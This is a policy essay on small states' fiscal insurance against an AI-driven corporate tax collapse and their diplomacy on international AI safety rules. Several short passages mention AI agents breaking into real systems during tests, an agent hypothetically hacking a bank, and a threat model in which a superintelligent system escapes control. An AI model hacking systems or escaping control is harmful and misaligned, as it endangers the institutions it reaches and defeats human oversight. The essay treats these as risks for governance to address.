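Ireland's funds would not help much if receipts collapsed soon. The larger one is meant to help pay for an ageing population, and the government can't draw on it before 2041 without changing the law. The smaller one should reach about €14 billion by 2030. A quarter of that is €3.5 billion, compared with a stress-test deficit of nearly €30 billion. Stopping payments into both funds would help a little more. A country that wants insurance against an AI bust needs a fund it can use within months and a written test for when to use it.

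Ireland is also borrowing to save. From 2026 to 2030 it plans to add €75.9 billion to its funds, including the one that pays social insurance benefits, while government debt rises by €30 billion. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council objects that the new funds were supposed to hold risky tax receipts, but ministers now spend most of those receipts.

Borrowing to invest can still make sense. If a government borrows $10 billion at 3.5 percent and earns 7 percent on shares, it gains $350 million a year and has money available if lenders refuse to provide more, as happened to Ireland in 2010. But if the shares halve in value, the government loses $5 billion, or about 14 years of that gain, and still owes the whole loan.

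### How long the example economy's fund would last

The example economy would lose $9 billion a year if its corporate tax revenue of $15 billion fell by 60 percent, slightly less than the fall in Ireland's stress test. If the government had been spending all its corporate tax, its $50 billion savings fund could fill that gap for about five and a half years, assuming no investment return (50 ÷ 9).

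The fund would probably run out sooner than this. If half of it were in shares and their prices halved, it would start with $37.5 billion. If revenue from other taxes, worth $60 billion a year, also fell by 5 percent, the gap would be $12 billion a year. The fund would then last a little over three years.

The savings rule matters as much as the size of the fund. Suppose the government counts half of its corporate tax as excess and saves all of that half, as Norway does with oil income. Its budget then relies on $7.5 billion of corporate tax. When receipts fall to $6 billion, it stops saving and the gap is $1.5 billion a year. If it instead saves only one sixth of its corporate tax, roughly what the council expected of Ireland in June, its budget relies on $12.5 billion and the gap is $6.5 billion a year.

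A government that spends all its corporate tax revenue should use a savings fund to give itself time to adjust. If the example economy reduced the $9 billion gap by $1.5 billion a year through tax rises and lower spending, it would draw $31.5 billion before the gap closed. If it waited two years to start, it would draw $49.5 billion, nearly the whole fund. Ministers would be tempted to wait, because nobody outside the finance ministry would notice a problem during those two years.

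### Owning AI shares

A country that might lose income abroad because of AI could buy shares in the companies that would receive it. Some governments already have large investments in AI companies through their savings. In mid-2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund held 1.35 percent of Microsoft, worth about $50 billion, and an even more valuable stake in Nvidia. GIC, which manages most of Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and Singapore's state investor Temasek and Qatar's sovereign fund also took part.

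To work out how many shares a hedge needs, divide the loss by the rise in price that would accompany it:

shares needed = loss to cover ÷ proportional rise in share price

The example economy's $9 billion annual gap adds up to $45 billion over five years. To earn that much if AI shares doubled, it would need to hold $45 billion of them, or 90 percent of its fund. If they rose by half, it would need $90 billion, far more than it has.

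| What happens over five years | Corporate tax | $45 billion of AI shares | Total with AI shares | Total with cash instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and taxable profits move abroad | −$45 billion | +$45 billion | 0 | −$45 billion |
| AI succeeds and profits stay | No change | +$45 billion | +$45 billion | 0 |
| AI investment collapses | −$45 billion | −$22.5 billion | −$67.5 billion | −$45 billion |

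The shares work as a hedge only in the first row. In the last row, they would halve in value just as corporate tax revenue fell, and the fund would have $27.5 billion left, enough for three years instead of five and a half. Insurance should make the worst outcome less bad, but a large AI holding makes it worse for any country that already taxes AI companies.

In 2019 Norway's government decided to sell its sovereign wealth fund's shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas, because so much of the country's wealth was already under the North Sea. Ireland could similarly leave Microsoft, Apple and Eli Lilly out of its savings funds. It would give up some returns in a boom, but it would also collect more tax from those companies.

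A country with no large AI taxpayers has a better case for owning AI shares. If it exports translation or software services, advances in AI could reduce its income while AI share prices rise. An ordinary world share fund may hold enough AI shares, since the largest American technology companies made up about a fifth of world stock-market value at the end of 2025. If the example economy held $35 billion in such a fund, about $7 billion would be in those companies.

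Even well-diversified funds carry this risk. Norway's fund managers estimated in 2025 that a sharp correction in AI shares could reduce the fund's value by about a third. Stakes in private AI companies are even harder to sell in a crisis. Owning a stake also doesn't guarantee access to the company's models, as Gulf investors in Anthropic found in June 2026.

For the example economy, the sensible approach is to hold perhaps two or three years of the possible gap, or $18 billion to $27 billion, in short-term foreign government bonds and the rest in a broad share fund. The bonds would earn little in good years, but they would let the government avoid selling shares after a crash.

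### Taxes, spending and debt

A broader tax base reduces the risk itself. Excluding the excess, Irish government revenue is now low as a share of national income by historical standards, mainly because taxes on consumption have fallen. Income tax can't easily make up the difference, since the highest-earning 20 percent of employees already pay 76 percent of the income tax collected through payrolls, and many of them work for the same multinationals. Property and consumption taxes are steadier because houses and shoppers don't move abroad for tax reasons.

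Raising these taxes in a crisis would hurt households. If households in the example economy spend $125 billion a year on taxed goods and services, each percentage point of value-added tax raises at most $1.25 billion, so replacing the whole $9 billion would take more than seven points. Adding one point every second year while the economy is strong would be much easier on them, though voters may reasonably ask why a government with a surplus needs more of their money.

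Slowing spending growth is politically easier than cutting spending because nobody loses a service they already have. The council thinks the Irish economy can sustainably grow 2.5 to 3 percent a year, or about 4.5 to 5 percent with normal inflation, and suggests a law that holds net spending growth to that rate. The law would allow exceptions in emergencies, protect public investment and exclude changes in unemployment costs from the limit. If the example economy's $75 billion of spending grew 9 percent a year instead of 5, it would be spending about $20 billion a year more after five years, which is more than it collects in corporate tax.

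EU rules do little to restrain Irish budgets. The European Commission takes no action while debt stays below 60 percent of GDP and the deficit below 3 percent, and multinationals inflate Irish GDP, which lowers both ratios. In November the Commission forecast that the Irish surplus would halve by 2028 (The Irish Times, *State’s budget surplus will halve by 2028 as spending outpaces revenue*, 2026). A small state outside the EU lacks even this outside check, so its own budget law and watchdog matter more.

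Low debt is the third form of insurance. Ireland's net debt (what the government owes minus its easily sold assets) will probably be about 40 percent of national income at the end of 2026, so it could borrow heavily in an emergency. If the example economy borrowed to cover its whole $45 billion gap, its debt would rise by 18 percent of GDP, and interest at 4 percent would cost $1.8 billion a year, or 2.4 percent of current tax revenue. That is affordable if lenders believe the loss is temporary. When lenders suspect that a country has lost its tax base for good, they charge much higher interest, so a government should not rely on borrowing alone.

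### The case for building now

Irish ministers argue that the country has more urgent uses for the money than a savings fund. The finance minister, Simon Harris, told the council in December 2025 that a large budget was needed partly to pay for critical infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025). A country short of housing and electricity may earn more from a new power line than from shares in foreign companies, and the line could also attract businesses that pay tax for decades. AI strengthens this argument because investors choose sites partly by how soon they can get a grid connection.

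The council agrees that Ireland needs the infrastructure but gives two reasons against paying for it with windfall money. The work will take decades, so it needs funding that will last as long. Also, most of the windfall is not being spent on building. Nearly 80 percent of the planned increase of almost €50 billion in annual spending between 2025 and 2030 is for day-to-day costs such as pay and benefits.

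The second reply is stronger. A government could meet the first by using windfalls only for projects with a fixed cost and an end date, such as a single transmission line, and paying for maintenance from ordinary taxes. It would also have to check that builders have spare capacity. Ireland has record employment, so extra projects may only raise construction prices. The council estimates that if public spending grew by 9 percent a year instead of 5, Irish prices would be 1.7 percent higher by 2030, costing an average household about €1,000 a year.

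Infrastructure can't be sold quickly to pay nurses in a bad year, so a country with no accessible savings should build a reserve that covers at least two years of possible losses ($18 billion in the example economy) before it spends further windfalls on construction. Once it has that reserve, a good power line may well be a better investment than another billion dollars of shares.

### Signs that the budget is becoming unsafe

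The share of corporation tax that a government saves is probably the most useful single figure. Ireland's surplus equalled 37 percent of corporation tax in 2022 and 34 percent in 2025. The council expected 25 percent in 2026 and 4 percent in 2029. If the share falls in years of record receipts, the budget is coming to rely on the windfall, whatever the size of the headline surplus.

Spending overruns deserve equal attention because they tend to become permanent. Excluding 2020 to 2022, Irish day-to-day spending has exceeded its budget every year since 2014, by 2.6 percent on average. If the example economy overspent its $75 billion budget by the same proportion and carried each overrun into the next year's base, it would be spending almost $10 billion a year more than planned after five years. This would damage the budget as much as losing 60 percent of corporate tax, and it could happen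 without an AI bust.

A finance ministry can combine these figures into one number, the years of cover, by dividing the money it could use within six months by the yearly gap that a 60 percent fall in corporate tax would leave. It should first exclude any fund it can't legally use and halve the value of its shares. The example economy, with its fund split evenly between bonds and shares, has about four years of cover. If the number falls while receipts rise, the government should slow spending growth at the next budget, while it can still do so without cutting anything.

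## Influencing international rules

A savings fund can support a government through a bad year, but it doesn't affect how developers test frontier models or whom they tell when one fails. Larger countries will write most of the rules on testing and reporting. However, small states have started several agreements that larger countries later joined, and a ministry should study how they did it before committing its few diplomats to AI.

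### How small states have changed rules before

In August 1967 Malta, which had about 320,000 people and had been independent for three years, asked the United Nations General Assembly to discuss the ocean floor, as any member state could. Its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, expected rich countries to mine the seabed and place weapons there, and he proposed treating the area beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly set up a committee that December and adopted the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which includes the principle, took effect in 1994, 27 years after Pardo's proposal. The United States won changes to the mining rules but never ratified the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under American law.

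In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of an international criminal court. UN lawyers had drafted plans for one in the early 1950s, but Cold War disputes stopped the work. Prime Minister A. N. R. Robinson asked the General Assembly to return to it because drug traffickers were more than small Caribbean courts could handle. The Assembly sent the question to the International Law Commission, a standing body of legal experts, which finished a draft in 1994. By then the atrocities in Yugoslavia and Rwanda had given larger countries their own reasons to want a court, and a text was ready for them. Governments adopted the court's statute in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China among those opposed, and it took effect in 2002. The statute does not cover drug trafficking, the crime Robinson had wanted the court for.

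Island states got the 1.5 °C climate goal into the Paris Agreement by pressing for a scientific review and building a coalition. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference they failed to get the goal adopted but won a promise to review the evidence. In 2015 experts reported that 2 °C of warming was not a safe limit. At the Paris conference that December, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, brought together rich and poor countries, including the EU and the United States, behind a stronger text. Governments agreed to stay well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C. In return, the islands accepted wording the United States wanted, which ruled out compensation claims. The year 2024 was already more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

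In each case someone had a specific proposal before the large powers had fixed their positions, and skilled diplomats pursued it for years in a forum where a small country's vote or consent counted. Holding the chair also helps, because the chair usually decides which draft the negotiators work from. Singapore's Tommy Koh presided over the last two years of the seabed treaty negotiations. But none of these campaigns made the United States do something it had decided against. The rules mainly bound the countries that accepted them, and even the climate goal took about seven years to get from Copenhagen to a treaty in force.

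A small state can no longer be early in raising concerns about AI in general, so it would have to pick a much narrower issue to be first. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN's annual gathering, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### What small states have built for AI

The Forum of Small States has 108 of the UN's 193 members, which is a majority of the General Assembly but 21 votes short of the two thirds needed on important questions. It is an informal group and rarely votes as one. Its best-known work on AI is IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator compiled with Rwanda's technology ministry after asking members what they lacked. Members named money, data, expertise and a large enough home market. Another 24 countries commented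 or contributed. The playbook gives practical examples, such as Estonia training a tenth of its public employees in digital skills each year, which an official in Suriname or Lesotho can borrow without hiring a consultant. But it is a collection of practices, and members have not used it to agree on anything to ask of developers or producer states.

Singapore has helped bring the rival powers together. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Two months later, Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists that included participants from the United States and China, and from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Euronews, 2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research priorities the meeting agreed on: how to measure a system's risks, how to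 build trustworthy systems, and how to control them after release.

A follow-up meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes, the EU's AI Office and the Shanghai AI Lab. A companion report covers the risks of AI agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. Researchers in rival countries therefore have a common list of problems, which is useful because much safety research helps everyone. Neither version requires governments to fund the research or companies to delay a model.

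National testing institutes formed a network in May 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble*. Singapore was the only small state with its own seat, while Ireland and Estonia take part through the EU. The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 several members tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

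Membership gives a small state methods and contacts it could not develop alone, but no authority over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on their findings.

The annual AI summits have produced even fewer binding commitments. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration without concrete commitments to regulate, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Switzerland and the UAE will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the UAE will host again in 2028, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. Hosts draft the agenda and usually the first text, so the Geneva summit will give one small state a role that Malta had to create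 for itself.

### Openings at the UN and in Paris

Small states helped to set up the UN's two new AI bodies. Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiations that created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. According to IT-Online, the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve independently of their governments. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the panel started work even though the United States had voted against the appointments.

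Secretary-General António Guterres noted that 111 of the countries taking part in the Dialogue had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can give orders to developers, but the panel can supply evidence, much as the scientific review did for the island states. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. In a November brief, the panel therefore encouraged countries to test AI in their own languages, which a small state can do better than a developer in California.

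Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power.

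A year is very short compared with the time taken on the seabed, the court or the climate goal. It could be enough to agree on a common vocabulary and a reporting form, but almost certainly not to set up an inspectorate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to stop using a model in an emergency. She called the switch "a condition of the sale". A government can write this condition into its own purchasing contracts, and ask banks and utilities to do the same, without waiting for a treaty.

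Finland and Norway have taken a more conventional route. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published in September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and UN members to explore a new institution that could set and verify standards. Half of the 20 countries have fewer than 10 million people, and neither the United States nor China signed. Finland, Norway and Singapore signed although they belong to Pax Silica, so membership of an American-led group has not stopped small states from asking for more oversight.

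Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded this call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

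In the Paris Call of 9 November, Finland, other governments and leading AI developers pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). By the Bridgetown summit, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. But The Next Web reported that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Macron wants to make accepting the principles a condition of market access. The EU could attempt this, but a country of five million is too small to do so.

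American policy has been moving the other way. In September President Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Even the G7 left the Hiroshima process, its own AI reporting scheme, out of its leaders' statements in June, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

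### The proposal to stop superintelligence from outside

Some researchers fear superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work, and think that testing and reporting are far from enough. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) argues that whoever automates AI research first may gain a lead that nobody can close. Countries outside the race would then lose their independence, or everyone could die if the system escaped control. The paper calls allying with a superpower and hoping it behaves well a "Vassal's Wager".

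Their alternative is a binding agreement among countries that do not build frontier AI. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the agreement crossed a defined line in dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect only once its members had 20 percent of both world GDP and population, so early signatories would not have to face a superpower alone.

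The population threshold is the harder one to reach. The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call have roughly 15 percent of world GDP but only 6 percent of world population. With the rest of the EU, they would have about 25 percent of GDP and still under 10 percent of population. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Those governments would have to accept a confrontation with the United States or China, and many of them want more access to AI.

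Members would also have to give up American models, the same cut-off that earlier sections tried to guard against. Using the earlier figures, this would cost the example economy $2 billion a year with a good fallback and up to $20 billion without one, before any American retaliation. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and thinks the coalition could remove much of that risk, will find this cheap. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether outside pressure can change what Washington and Beijing do.

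*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Californian research institute MIRI, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. MIRI accepts that the political will for this is lacking. Amadori and colleagues would use MIRI's verification rules in their own agreement, which they see as a way to push the superpowers into joining. Until the United States and China act, a small state could do little under MIRI's plan beyond offering inspectors, a neutral site and a prepared treaty text, as it might have done for the International Criminal Court.

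Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) rejects trying to govern frontier developers from abroad. It argues that the EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and that a developer who finds a rule too burdensome can ask the American government to fight it. In Leicht's view, foreign rules worked best when mid-level officials negotiated them quietly, and AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht also thinks such campaigns do harm, because they let American opponents dismiss safety measures as European imports and use up a country's limited leverage on a global mission when its own workers and infrastructure need protection. Leicht praises the honesty of the plan by Amadori and colleagues but calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", under which each member would gain a lot by defecting.

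Events since January mostly support Leicht's view of power. The United States signed neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the Paris Call, and it restricted frontier models in June under its own law and for its own reasons. Leicht seems less right about what small governments consider to be in their interest. Ten of them signed the September call after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests. A country with only one customs system has its own interest in preventing such break-ins, so its concern is hardly purely altruistic. The ten governments also asked for much less than Amadori and colleagues do.

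Leicht's objection applies only partly to testing and incident reporting, because much of that work doesn't need a foreign developer's consent. Schwab and colleagues accept that countries without a frontier developer cannot write treaties that bind the laboratories, but argue that they can build the institutions and procedures to support such treaties and close gaps in their own law first. A health ministry can already require its hospitals to report serious AI failures, and can add near misses, which existing laws often leave out. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 reported AI incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They also cite Chatham House's view that real coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on. If that is right, a modest reporting system set up now could matter a great deal later, as the Law Commission's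 draft did in 1994.

Pooling reports also helps before any crisis. Suppose each essential service has a 5 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. A country with 40 such services would expect about two failures a year, too few to reveal a pattern, while ten similar countries together would expect about 20. If six of those involve the same model failing in the same way, the group has evidence that the model's developer will want to see. Companies and ministries dislike admitting failure, so the reports should be confidential, and those who report promptly should not be fined.

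### A plan for five people

A ministry with five people working on AI diplomacy has about 1,100 working days a year for it. If following one forum takes 150 days, including travel and coordination at home, the team could follow seven forums but lead no proposals. If leading a proposal takes 450 days, the team could lead one, follow two other forums and keep 350 days for other work, including emergencies such as an AI model becoming unavailable. These figures are assumptions, but any realistic ones lead to a similar trade-off.

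A small state should choose an issue before it chooses a forum. The issue should come from the country's own exposure account, and the draft rule should fit on two pages and be useful even if only ten countries adopt it. A common form for reporting AI incidents meets all of these conditions. A more ambitious choice is protection for essential services when a producer state withdraws a model. Neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor Guterres's proposal covers this, although small states have more to lose from a withdrawal than anyone else. The draft could require every producer state to grant the exemption for named critical operators that a small state might otherwise seek from Washington alone.

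Such an exemption has a precedent. In December 2022 Ireland, then an elected member of the UN Security Council, secured a resolution that protects humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. It did so by writing the text with the United States, the country whose consent mattered most. The Council adopted the resolution by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining.

The choice of forum depends on whose consent the proposal needs.

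| Forum | Next opening | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regional group, such as the Nordic and Baltic states | Norway's chairmanship in 2027 | Starting a shared incident form quickly | Anything that needs American action |
| The testing network | All year | Tests in small languages, common methods | Enforcement |
| The AI summit | Geneva, 2027 | Promises by producer states and companies | Binding law |
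| The UN Dialogue and framework talks | New York, 2027 | Broad support, a mandate for a permanent body | Speed |

The incident form could start in a regional group and go to the UN after collecting a year of real reports. The exemption for essential services should start in private talks with Washington and go to Geneva once a few American officials support it. Taking the exemption straight to the General Assembly might win a vote but alienate the United States, the only country that could carry it out.

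Four or five partners are enough to start. One should be a larger country with trade weight, such as Canada. Another should come from a different region, since a proposal from five Nordic countries will seem to serve Nordic interests. The group also needs a testing institute that can answer technical questions, and Singapore's is an obvious choice. The ministry should offer to chair the group or maintain the draft, which takes staff time but gives a small country more influence than another speech would. It should keep the same person on the subject for at least three years, because a diplomat who moves after eighteen months takes most of their contacts with them.

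Before it starts, the ministry should write down the conditions under which it would stop. It could give itself a year to get the text into an official draft or win a partner outside its region, and two years to have at least three countries using the form or one producer state applying the exemption. It should also stop if negotiators remove the operative clause and keep the preamble, or if a partner threatens something that would do more harm than the rule would do good. If a larger country takes over the proposal under its own name, the ministry should let it and move its staff to the next issue.
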